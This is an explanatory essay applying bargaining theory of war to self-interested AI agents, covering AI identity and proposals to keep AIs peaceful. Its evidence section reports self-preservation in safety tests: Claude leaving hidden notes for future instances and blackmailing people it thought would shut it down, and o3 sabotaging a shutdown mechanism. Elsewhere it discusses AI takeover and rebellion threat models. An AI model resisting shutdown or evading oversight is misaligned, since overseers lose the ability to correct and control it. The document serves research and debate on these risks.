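# Would self-interested AI agents in a competitive world fight, or compromise and trade?

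## The question and the argument for peace

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. Suppose two agents want the same data centre. Each wants the processors to run its own jobs and does not care how the other fares. They could fight by cutting each other's power or corrupting each other's software. They could also split the machines, or one could take the whole building and pay the other to look elsewhere. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem among people and states for decades. Many of them would say that rational parties will usually find a deal, because fighting wastes some of what they are fighting over. Whether this also holds for self-interested AI agents is disputed.

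Some of the dispute is about words, since people use "conflict" for anything from a price war to an invasion. Here, *conflict* means an attempt to gain by force, sabotage or carried-out threats that destroys value the parties could have divided. Outbidding a rival for the lease on a data centre is not conflict, even if the rival ends up with no processors. A *compromise* is a division of what is in dispute that each party accepts instead of fighting, such as each taking half the data centre's racks. *Trade* is a voluntary exchange that leaves each party better off by its own standard. It can happen without any dispute, as when an agent with spare processors exchanges some of them for another agent's spare electricity.

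Whether an agent will accept a compromise depends on its *war payoff*, which is what it expects from fighting, after its costs. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses numbers that fit the data centre well enough. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of the prize. The winner gets the remaining four fifths, so each side's war payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original data centre. An agent that could get only 0.3 by agreement would do better to fight. But an equal split gives each side 0.5, so moving from fighting to splitting is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

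Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome to the one they got. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do.) The fight over the data centre was costly in this sense, even though the winner got 0.8 and an even split would have given it only 0.5. The loser got nothing, so both would have preferred a division of 0.9 for the winner and 0.1 for the loser. Clifton uses the term "inefficiency puzzle of war" for the question of why intelligent agents would ever end up in such a position.

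The argument also assumes a *competitive world*, meaning one with many agents, none able to dictate to all the rest, in which those that gain resources gain influence. An agent that could crush everybody else without losing anything would have little reason to bargain. People who expect compromise tend to think such an agent is unlikely to appear, because a takeover requires more power as everyone's technology improves. Inventing a gun does not make you very powerful if other people can have guns too, and in the same way, being very clever gives an agent no overwhelming advantage if many others are also very clever.

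### Where the debate comes from

The gun example comes from Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economic growth and has done a good deal to bring economic models of war into arguments about AI. The models predate his work, and both he and Goldstein draw on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, "Rationalist Explanations for War".

The clearest dated statement of Barnett's case is in his April 2024 comments on Chris Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). Leong had linked to a paper in which Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because taking power from humans would serve a wide range of goals that an AI might have. Barnett replied on 16 April that this argument proves too much, because large countries also have goals that differ from their neighbours', and most of the time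 they do not try to conquer the world. He thinks the common view in social science is that they hold back more because they would lose too much than because they think conquest is wrong. A violent takeover is risky and wastes resources, and an agent can usually expect to do better by trading, negotiating and getting rich within the law.

Dung was largely unpersuaded. He replied that it seems plausible that a single, unified human agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else's freedom or welfare would try to take control. He conceded that the outcome becomes hard to predict if the agent is not unified or has some concern for others. A competitive world has no such unified agent, so much of this disagreement is about which kind of world we will be in.

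Barnett also asked whether genetically engineered humans much smarter than the rest of us, or emulations of human brains running on computers, would try to disempower ordinary people. In his experience, most people predict trade and compromise in both cases, and say AI is different because enhanced humans and emulations would share our values. Barnett replies that the economic models never relied on shared values; they predict compromise because fighting is costly. He is right about the models, but the comparisons support his case less than he suggests, since people may have predicted peace precisely because they were imagining beings with human sympathies.

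On 17 April Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on decision theory and AI risk, took the other side, and he and Barnett debated for most of that day. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, later wrote the paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* In the forum post introducing it, he cites a comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai as part of the inspiration. He says the thread was on LessWrong, but the April 2024 exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, so he may have had another conversation between them in mind. *AI & Society* published the paper on 17 July 2025, and the paginated version appeared in the January 2026 issue.

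### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case for peace runs like this.

1. *The agents are self-interested and their goals do not overlap.* Barnett takes this from economics, where a standard simple model treats each person as having no goals in common with a random stranger. He wants the pessimistic assumption, because he thinks the conclusion survives it.
2. *Fighting destroys part of the prize.* Goldstein builds this into his model as a certainty, and Barnett makes the same point about violent takeovers.
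3. *So some division is better than fighting for each agent.* Goldstein states this step, following Fearon, for two parties who agree on their chances of winning.
4. *Rational agents find such a division and keep to it.* Barnett expects them to find one, provided that they have adequate information and are able to communicate and negotiate. Goldstein treats keeping to it as a separate condition, and he doubts that AIs and humans would meet it.
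5. *Among many agents, repeated settlement hardens into law.* Barnett again, in other forum comments. Property, contract and finance spread among humans, he argues, because they helped people to coordinate, and the habit of respecting them came afterwards. He expects rational AI agents with similar problems to arrive at similar habits.

Barnett comes nearest to holding all five, but he spreads them over several conversations, and the chain as a whole is a reconstruction.

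Some of these steps are more secure than others. The third follows from the second almost by arithmetic. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the data centre, avoiding it saves a fifth that the parties can use to make a deal more attractive. This is the core of what political scientists call the bargaining model of war. The fourth step is a claim about behaviour, and it depends heavily on the conditions that Barnett attaches to it. He speaks of parties who have the option of "communicating and negotiating successfully". Read strictly, that comes close to assuming the result, since parties who negotiate successfully do not go to war. It would be more useful to know how often AI agents would have that option, which can't be worked out from the model.

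The fifth step, from deals to law, is a different kind of claim. Two agents can settle a dispute over a data centre without creating a court that will protect a third agent's data centre next year. Some people now try to close this gap by designing the law in advance. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Assadi proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, make contracts, and hold any kind of property that a human can hold. This moves the argument from prediction to policy. Such proposals would be less necessary if AI agents would develop law on their own.

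### Impossible, rare, or not the default

"Rational agents would compromise" could mean that war between them is impossible, that it is rare, or only that it is not the default. On the last reading, we should expect two agents in a dispute to settle unless there is some particular reason to expect otherwise. This is the weakest of the three claims, and a defense of it can easily be mistaken for proof that war is impossible.

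Barnett argues that war is not the default, though no one in this exchange thinks it is impossible. When Wei Dai suggested that human irrationality could bring about a war with AIs, Barnett was willing to call such a war "merely plausible (say >10% chance)". He gave no upper bound and no time period. He observes that human wars happen frequently, though at any given time the vast majority of people are not living in a war zone.

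Even if war is not the default outcome of any one dispute, the chance of a war somewhere rises with the number of agents. If each dispute has a 99% chance of ending in a settlement, peace is overwhelmingly the default. But across a hundred independent disputes, the chance that at least one ends in war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A competitive world of AI agents would presumably have far more than a hundred disputes. How worrying this is depends on how far a single fight spreads and how much it destroys, and the claim that war is not the default doesn't cover either.

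Wei Dai disputed even the weak version. After looking into the game theory of war, he thought economists were still rather confused about it. He agreed that the simplest model predicts settlement, but wars happen anyway, and he knew of no consensus on which of the more complicated models explains them best. Many departures from the simplest model predict war, so war among agents that care only about outcomes "may well be the default in some sense". In one such departure, the two sides disagree about who would win, and each holds out for more than the other will grant. In another, which he thought the likelier cause, there may be no way of keeping the peace that both sides trust and that takes fewer resources than the war it prevents.

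Barnett replied to the first of these. He said that humans are already irrational and most of them are not at war, and asked why replacing one of two irrational parties with a rational one would make things worse. Wei Dai answered that humans can judge their chances against one another from a long record of fighting, but have no record of fighting AIs. He also asked how humans, if they kept the peace, could know that a stronger AI faction would not dispossess them later. Barnett's next comment took up a different point, and the question went unanswered in that thread.

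Both men's inferences are weaker than they look, because each depends on how common the conditions that lead to war would be among AI agents. Many variants of a model predict war, but that is little evidence of how often war happens, since a theorist can write down any number of variants and some describe situations that seldom arise. The simplest model's prediction of peace is also little evidence until we know how often real agents resemble the ones in the model.

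They also disagreed about what human history shows. Wei Dai thinks people would fight even more without empathy. Barnett pointed out that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggested wealth, trade and older populations as other possible reasons for today's relative peace, though he wasn't confident in any of them. His point is evidence against empathy as the explanation for the decline in war, but people might still fight more without it, as Wei Dai claims. That claim matters here because the first step of the argument removes empathy.

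### Conflict among AIs, and conflict between AIs and humans

The data centre example at the start had an AI on each side, but most of the writing in this debate is about whether AIs would fight humans. Goldstein's paper considers only that question, and only for AIs with roughly human-level power, because models of bargaining don't apply when one side is as much stronger as a person stepping on an anthill. A reader of his forum post objected that he seemed to imagine a unified human side facing a unified AI side. Goldstein replied that his paper discusses this issue without resolving it, and that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Barnett doubts that a war would divide neatly into humans against AIs.

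Some of Goldstein's reasons to expect war are much weaker when both parties are AIs. He worries that humans will be overconfident, that AIs and humans will analyse information in very different ways, and that nobody can tell how weapons made for one kind of body will work on the other. Two agents built on the same model might have none of these problems. His other reasons still apply. AI capabilities are hard for anyone to measure, and an agent whose rival may suddenly become much stronger has the same motive to strike early as a human government would.

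The two kinds of conflict also affect each other. Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything from humans. In one version of the model, humans can flee to a rival superintelligence, so each has a motive to treat them tolerably, provided the rivals haven't agreed to take everything from them. Clifton adds that a conflict very harmful to humans might not be bad by the AIs' own standards. The argument for peace is based only on the losses of the parties who are bargaining, so it gives no reason to expect two AI agents to avoid a fight whose damage falls on others.

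## What it means for an AI agent to want things for itself

Two agents running exactly the same program are still rivals if each wants the same data centre's processors for itself, because "itself" refers to a different agent in each case. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An *indexical preference* refers to the agent that holds it, as in "that I have more resources". An *agent-neutral preference* is for the world to be a certain way, regardless of who brings it about, as in "that there be more paperclips".

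*The problem of the essential indexical* (Perry, 1979) gives the best-known argument that the "I" matters. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that he was the shopper. Ted Sider asks in his lecture notes, *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, what changed in Perry's beliefs at that moment. Something must have changed, because Perry stopped following the trail. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he had not believed that *he* was making one. Perry argued that no description without an indexical can replace the "I" in that belief and still explain why he stopped.

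*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) covers desires as well as beliefs. David Lewis imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain in their world and one on the coldest. In Stephenson's (2009) summary, each god knows everything there is to know about the mountains, but not which one he is on. So a complete description of the world can leave out something that an agent cares about. Lewis called attitudes towards such things *de se*, or "of oneself", and attitudes towards statements about the world *de dicto*. He held that "the de se subsumes the de dicto but not vice versa" (quoted in Slater 1999). Wanting the world to be full of paperclips is much the same as wanting to be someone who lives in such a world, but no statement about the world captures a god's wish to be the one on the tallest mountain.

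Preferences can be written as a function *u(w, i)*, which gives how good a complete history of the world *w* is from the position of agent *i*. They are agent-neutral if *u(w, i)* = *u(w, j)* for every history and every pair of agents, so it never matters which agent you are. Otherwise they are indexical. Two copies of a program have the same function *u*, but each evaluates it with itself as *i*.

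This doesn't quite work for histories that contain no *i*. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's theory misrepresents many of our desires, because we often rank outcomes in which we do not exist. A paperclip maximiser that would melt itself down to make the last few paperclips has a preference like that. For agent-neutral preferences it is simpler to drop the *i* and write *u(w)*. Philosophers still argue about how essential indexicals are, and Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, argues that there are some, at least in the sense he meant. The argument about AI agents needs only the weaker claim that what an agent wants can depend on which agent it is.

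Indexical preferences aren't always selfish. A mother who wants her own child to get the last place at a school has an indexical preference, and so does an agent that wants its own user to win an auction, but most people wouldn't call either selfish. An agent can also want resources for itself without wishing anyone else harm.

Self-preservation can also be a misleading sign that an agent wants things for itself. A paperclip maximiser will usually try to stay switched on, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. But it will agree to be replaced by a machine that makes twice as many, while an agent that values its own survival as an end in itself will refuse.

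### Three disputes over ten units

Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide 10 units of resources, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. A gets *x* units and B gets the rest. A stranger elsewhere has another 10 units that neither of them can take.

| The two agents | Value to A | Value to B | Interest in the stranger's 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a paperclip maximiser | 10 | 10 | Both want paperclips made from them |
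| Two copies of an agent that wants resources for itself | *x* | 10 − *x* | None |
| A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser | *x* | 10 − *x* | A wants paperclips, B wants staples |

The two paperclip maximisers have nothing to dispute. However they divide the units, the world ends up with 10 paperclips. If a fight destroyed 2 units, there would be 8, which is worse for both no matter who won. If one of them were better at making paperclips, both would want that one to have all the units.

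Two copies of a paperclip maximiser, A and B, have no dispute over resources as long as each knows what the other wants. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is a staple maximiser. If a unit of resources makes one paperclip, A expects only 0.9 paperclips from each unit B holds, so A would rather hold the units itself. If B has the same doubt about A, the two are in dispute again. Doubts like this may be common. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects that many misaligned AIs (those whose goals differ from what people intended) will either want things for themselves or be very unsure what they would value on reflection. AIs that are unsure of their own values would also be less sure that other AIs share them.

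The two self-interested copies have a dispute even though their code is identical, because every unit that A gains is a unit that B loses. The paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser face the same arithmetic over these 10 units.

The difference is in the last column. The self-interested agents don't care what the stranger does with units they can't have. The other two care a great deal, and would give something up to persuade the stranger to make the right product. These two also care what people will want a thousand years from now. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes a common picture of AI risk in which the battle is over who gets to turn the galaxies into their favoured patterns. That battle is between agents with rival agent-neutral goals. Self-interested agents could also fight over galaxies, but only over ones they expected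 to own.

### How much "me" covers

A person who wants things for herself knows roughly who "herself" is, but this is much less clear for an AI agent. Its "self" could be one running instance, which might exist for a single conversation. It could also be the weights, the file of learned numbers that every instance of a model runs on, or a line of successors, including the later versions that a developer trains to replace the current one.

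Suppose four agents are running. Two are instances of a model called M1, one is an instance of its successor M2, and the last is an instance of N, a model from another company. All four want resources for "me". If that means the running instance, there are four parties and six pairs that might fall out. If it means the weights, the two instances of M1 are on the same side, which leaves three parties and three pairs. If it means the line of successors, M1 and M2 are also on the same side, and the only dispute left is with N. (How such blocs treat everybody else is a further problem.)

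What an agent identifies with also changes what it counts as a loss. An agent that identifies with its running instance loses everything when the conversation ends, but it also has little use for a data centre next year. One that identifies with its weights loses little when a conversation ends, but has reason to resist retraining that would change it. One that identifies with a line of successors may see retraining as part of its development rather than as a loss.

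Some arguments for peace depend on what an agent counts as itself. Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, suggests that AIs would not want a norm of seizing wealth from obsolete agents, since each of them will be obsolete one day. This gives an agent that identifies with its present weights a good reason to oppose the norm. But an agent that identifies with its successors might let them take everything it owns, and object only if outsiders did.

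Developers may be able to choose where one AI agent ends and another begins. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, treats this boundary as a design decision. His example is a fleet of self-driving cars that get the same software updates and learn from one another's data, which makes it awkward to think of each car as having its own AI. But an owner may expect her car to put her safety first, and Conitzer cites an argument that people would be unlikely to buy cars that didn't. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, selfish cars could save more lives overall because more people would buy them.

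The boundary between agents can also fall in different places for different purposes. Conitzer notes that cars could put their own passengers first while sharing all their data, or be altruistic on the road and keep their data private. In the first case, the same AI could be many parties in a dispute about the road but one party in a dispute about data. He also thinks we might regard a system as several agents if its designer erases its memory whenever it starts to work for a new user.

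Shared code may make a dispute between agents easier to settle, even when it doesn't remove the dispute. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make meeting on a road, each able to drive aggressively or defensively. Each does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both do better if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Because they run the same algorithm, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so one might think that even a selfish car should drive defensively. Most economists would disagree, because one car's choice has no causal effect on the other's. Conitzer thinks the argument has some merit but is wary of the general theories behind it. The argument would offer little help against a rival with different code.

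The boundary may also move over time. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that an agent might change its own preferences because a future self with different wants would be better at getting what its present self wants. For example, a bargainer might make itself more stubborn. An agent that wants things for "me" would have to decide whether the stubborn version still counts as "me".

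### Whether self-interest makes conflict likelier

Indexical preferences remove shared goals. Unlike the two copies of the paperclip maximiser, the two self-interested copies can't trust each other with all 10 units. If AI agents would otherwise share one agent-neutral goal, making them self-interested creates disputes where there would have been none.

Self-interest could reduce conflict if AI agents would otherwise have different agent-neutral goals. An agent that wants resources for itself has no reason to object to how others live or what they do with their own property. It also has more to fear from a fight, because it gains nothing from a victory it does not survive. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would accept its own destruction if that led to enough extra paperclips. A self-interested agent may also be more cautious about gambles, which affects the deals it will accept.

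Self-interested wants might also have a limit. Suppose each agent is satisfied with 3 units. Two of them need only 6 of the 10, so there are 4 to spare and nothing to fight about. A paperclip maximiser that wants unlimited paperclips would never have enough. It is unclear whether selfish wants are limited in practice. People today are far richer than their ancestors, but it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of what they have. In a competitive world, an agent that stops at 3 units also loses influence to one that keeps acquiring more.

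Barnett's case for peace assumes that the agents share no goals, as economists assume of strangers. He distinguishes an agent that does what you want because it shares your values from one that does it because you pay it. He suggests that a human could hire a paperclip maximiser, which would spend its wages on paperclips. In restaurants, people peacefully cook for strangers every day because they are paid to.

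Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied under Barnett's post that people are neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned with each other. Most of us care less about a stranger than about ourselves, but we don't want the stranger to suffer. Byrnes worries that AIs will be less aligned with us than we are with one another. The restaurant example shows that people can deal with each other without sharing all their goals, but it doesn't settle his concern. The cook and the customer also live under the same laws and have some ordinary decency, and either could be part of the reason they cooperate.

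A commenter on the LessWrong page of *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* rejects the premise that it is bad for us whenever powerful beings with other goals join the world. If it were, the commenter argues, population growth would be bad for us too, because new people don't share our goals either. I don't think this should reassure AI developers much, since babies are born helpless and the people already here spend about twenty years raising them.

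### Where self-interested preferences might come from

Competition is one possible source of self-interest in AI agents. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values would lose out to agents that care only about power. The answer depends largely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which he takes from an essay by Paul Christiano. For example, someone who wants to maximise happiness can gather resources in exactly the same way as a paperclip maximiser, and they need to differ only in how they finally use those resources. If that is true of all goals, competition gives self-interested agents no special advantage.

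Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is a locust-like agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. He also sees a more gradual pressure, in which agents that start to value power and resources for their own sake gain an edge over those that value them as a means. Agents with good values may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie or needing to protect frail humans.

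How much this matters depends partly on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that they do, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics and is surprised by how confident other people are.

Even if Carlsmith is right, competition may not favour indexical preferences in particular. A locust could want *itself* to grow, or it could want growth no matter who grows. Two copies of a locust that wanted growth in general would have nothing to fight about, and they might beat two copies that each wanted its own growth and wasted resources fighting the other. So competition could favour agents that count all their copies as "me".

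Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If buyers can't reliably tell the mutants from the ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium and human consumption falls to zero. A machine that sacrificed itself to make two more would do very well in this model, because its line of copies would spread even though it did not survive.

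Another possible source of self-interest is that an agent senses and acts from a particular place. Your nerves run to your own stomach and not to your neighbour's, so your brain naturally keeps track of your own hunger. A robot with one battery and a trading agent with one account are in a similar position. This applies less to software that can read sensors and run jobs anywhere.

The main reason for doubt is that developers train today's models to serve people. The usual methods, as Hadfield and Koh describe them, reward outputs that human evaluators prefer or that fit principles the developer has written. Neither target includes what the model itself owns. But training doesn't always produce what developers intend. Hadfield and Koh note that after researchers trained one model to write insecure code, it advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin.

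Perfectly loyal assistants could also have disputes. If two people want the same flat and each sends a copy of the same assistant to negotiate, each copy wants its own user to get the flat. This is the same dispute as the one between the two self-interested copies, except that each copy wants something for its user instead of for itself. Hadfield and Koh add that owners could choose their agents' preferences to gain an edge in bargaining, and that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the value they are bargaining over.

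### Evidence from present models

Hadfield and Koh report that several research teams have found that language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility. A model could do this while wanting almost anything, such as more paperclips. Hadfield and Koh also cite 2025 work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that models have stable preferences. If a model's answers change with the wording of the question, we learn little from a single survey of what it values.

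Other evidence comes from behaviour in safety tests, which Hadfield and Koh report without saying how often it occurred. Anthropic's Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. It also tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism that would have turned it off.

An agent with a job to finish has the same reasons to stay switched on and to pass on what it knows, so this behavior isn't necessarily self-interested. If Claude did want something for itself, then judging by the notes, "itself" apparently included later instances as well as the one that was running.

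A better test would ensure that the task gets done whichever option the model chooses. Researchers could tell a model that the running instance, a fresh instance with the same weights, and a different company's model would all finish its task equally well, then see whether it would give something up to choose which one does. A model that cares only about the task should be indifferent between the three. One that identifies with its running instance should give something up to continue the task itself, and one that identifies with its weights should do so only to avoid handing the task to the other company's model. The researchers would need to vary the wording and repeat the choice many times, because a model trained on human writing may talk about survival as people do without acting on it when something is at stake.

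## Why a deal better than fighting usually exists

Two identical agents that each want a data centre for themselves have no common goal, so any reason to settle must come from what they would lose by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a reason requires few assumptions. He was writing about states, but his model contains only two parties, a prize and a way of fighting over it that harms both.

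### The bargaining range

Let the data centre be worth 1 to each agent. Under a deal, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins the whole data centre with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. For now, suppose both agents are *risk-neutral*, which means they value a 50% chance of getting the whole data centre exactly as much as getting half of it for certain.

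1. A's war payoff is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *a*, or *p* − *a*.
2. B's war payoff is 1 − *p* − *b*, by the same reasoning.
3. A prefers a deal to fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*.
4. B prefers a deal if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* being less than *p* + *b*.
5. So both agents prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total value that fighting would use up or destroy, so the range exists whenever that total is above zero.

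Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each agent would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.6 from fighting and B expects 0.2. These add up to 0.8, because the fight uses up the other 0.2. Any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. If A takes 0.7, each agent gets 0.1 more than it would expect from fighting.

In the even fight that destroys a fifth of the prize, each side's war payoff was 0.4, so the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. (Goldstein gives the range as *p*(1 − *d*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction destroyed. The second expression is B's war payoff, and the most that A can get is 1 minus that.)

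Fearon thinks that to explain a war, we have to explain why the two sides didn't make a deal they both preferred to fighting. The common explanation, that one side expected to gain from the war, leaves this out. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the building today and expects 0.6 from a fight. A would do much better by fighting than by leaving things as they are. But B, which expects only 0.2 from a fight, could offer A 0.65 and keep 0.35, and both would get more than they expect from fighting.

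Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that if B knows how much it would take to satisfy A, the model implies that B should hand it over, however much it is, because B then keeps everything the fight would have destroyed. But in the 1930s, Britain became less willing to let Hitler have what he wanted as it became more confident about what that was. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Powell takes such cases as a sign that something besides missing information can cause a war, such as promises that nobody can rely on.

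None of the five steps depends on what the agents want the processors for, which supports Barnett's point that these models don't rely on shared values. A doesn't have to like B. The two also don't have to be equally strong, because *p* can be any number from 0 to 1.

The model assumes that the agents that choose to fight bear some of the cost. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An AI agent that fights with disposable copies of itself, or whose owner pays for the damage, would be in much the same position as those leaders. If each side's cost in the first example falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.71, and it disappears if the costs fall to zero.

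The size of the costs relative to the prize also matters. A fight that costs each side $20 costs 20% of a $100 prize but only 0.2% of a $10,000 prize. The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is $40 wide in both cases, but it is a much smaller share of the larger prize, so an offer can more easily fall outside it.

### Unequal strength

In the model, a deal always exists, but it may leave one side with almost nothing. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning and a fight would cost each agent 0.5% of the building's value. Fighting is then worth 98.5% of the building to A and 0.5% to B, so both would accept a deal that gives B between 0.5% and 1.5%.

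If fighting would cost B 0.02, its war payoff is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so it would give up the whole building to avoid a fight. Any party would do the same if its cost of fighting were greater than its chance of winning.

The range also doesn't determine which deal the agents will choose. In the simplest version of the model that Powell describes, one side makes a single offer, which the other can only accept or refuse. The side making the offer gives its rival just enough to prevent a fight and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If A makes the offer in the 99% case, B gets about 0.5%. If B makes it, B gets about 1.5%, three times as much, even though neither side's strength has changed.

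Goldstein notes that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power becomes extreme. Lower costs narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, so peace between very unequal parties depends on a small margin. In this example, the range is 1 percentage point wide. If B thought its chance of winning was 3%, it would hold out for at least 2.5%, but A would give up no more than 1.5%, so there would be no deal.

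### Attitudes to risk

Agents may care about more than the average payoff of a gamble. Suppose an agent's utility from a share *x* is √*x*, so the first few racks matter more to it than the last few. Ignoring costs, a fight at even odds gives it an expected utility of 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5. A sure share of 0.25 is just as good, because √0.25 is also 0.5. Such an agent is *risk-averse*. An agent whose utility is *x*² is *risk-seeking*, and it needs a sure share of about 0.71 to match the same fight, because 0.71² is about 0.5.

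| A and B | Least A will take | Least B will take | Sure shares for A that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risk-averse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Risk-averse and risk-neutral | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Risk-averse and risk-seeking | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Both risk-seeking | 0.71 | 0.71 | None |

Two risk-averse agents would both prefer many possible splits of a data centre to fighting over it, even if fighting did no damage. Two risk-seeking agents would need 1.41 data centres between them before both preferred a sure split to such a fight. Heavy damage from fighting could still make them accept a sure split. If the fight would destroy a fifth of the building, each agent would still hold out for about 0.57 of the intact building. Both would accept an even split only if the fight would destroy at least 29% of it.

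Fearon doubts that many leaders have been risk-seeking, with Hitler as a possible exception. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets until he has nothing left. Any one risk-seeking agent would probably ruin itself this way, but in a world with many of them, a few might keep winning. If 1,024 agents kept staking everything on fights at even odds, about one would win ten in a row and become very rich.

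Caution also weakens an agent's bargaining position. A risk-averse agent will settle for as little as a quarter of the building, and a rival that knows this can offer it no more than that. An owner whose agent is less cautious can get better terms, and Hadfield and Koh worry about this kind of advantage.

Developers might make AI agents risk-averse for safety. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this as protection against an AI that wants to rebel against humans. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half of it in exchange for staying peaceful. The paper's main example is an AI whose utility from *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). This can never exceed 1, so the AI values the whole universe only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping their word,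 a promised payment of about $394 is enough to make it choose peace.

How much humans have to pay an AI in total depends on what the AI counts as itself. They have to pay every running instance if each cares only about its own pay, but a single payment is enough if the instances care equally about each other's pay.

The proposal fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to get paid. An AI that is 99% sure of winning and 98% sure of payment would rebel no matter how much money humans offered, because the value it places on money has an upper limit, and a larger payment can't make up for the lower chance of receiving it. The paper expresses cautious optimism that training can produce this kind of risk aversion and treats that as a reason to try, but it doesn't claim that developers have already succeeded.

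Even two risk-seeking agents can avoid a fight by tossing a coin for the building. Each then has an even chance of getting all of it, which is worth 0.5 to an agent whose utility is the square of its share. The fight that destroys a fifth of the building offers an even chance of four fifths, worth only 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. Powell shows that this works for any attitude to risk. Whatever the odds in a war, both sides should prefer a lottery with the same odds and no damage.

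The two agents would have to agree on the odds and find a method of drawing that neither can rig. The loser would also have to accept the result, which is harder, because after the draw it has nothing and a fight is still worth 0.32 to it. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but does little good if the loser can go to court afterwards. A sure split inside the bargaining range is more stable, because both sides still prefer it to a fight after they have made it, as long as neither side's strength changes.

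### Prizes that don't divide

Agents can share a data centre by the rack or by the hour. Other prizes are harder to share, such as Fearon's example of the Spanish throne, which only one prince can hold. If rivals A and B each value the throne at 1, have even chances of winning it, and would each lose 0.1 by fighting whoever wins, the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. But the only possible settlements give A everything or nothing, and neither is in the range.

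This is mainly a problem for rivals of similar strength. If A had a 95% chance of winning and the costs were the same, the top of the range would be above 1, so B would do better to give up the throne than to fight for it.

Rivals have three standard ways to create a settlement in between. One side can pay the other to give up its claim. With even chances and costs of 0.1, A could take the throne and pay B anything between 0.4 and 0.6 of its value. The United States made such purchases when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley also looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war that year anyway. Rivals can also take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia dons apparently did to share out construction contracts.

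Fearon supposes that nobody suggested taking turns in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The Habsburg candidate could have reigned for three years and the Hohenzollern for one, but alternating kings would have broken too many conventions. He concludes that when a prize seems indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics or something similar, not the prize itself. Powell cites later researchers who take indivisibility more seriously. Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and that disputed land comes to look that way as a dispute continues. Goddard argues that whether something seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain.

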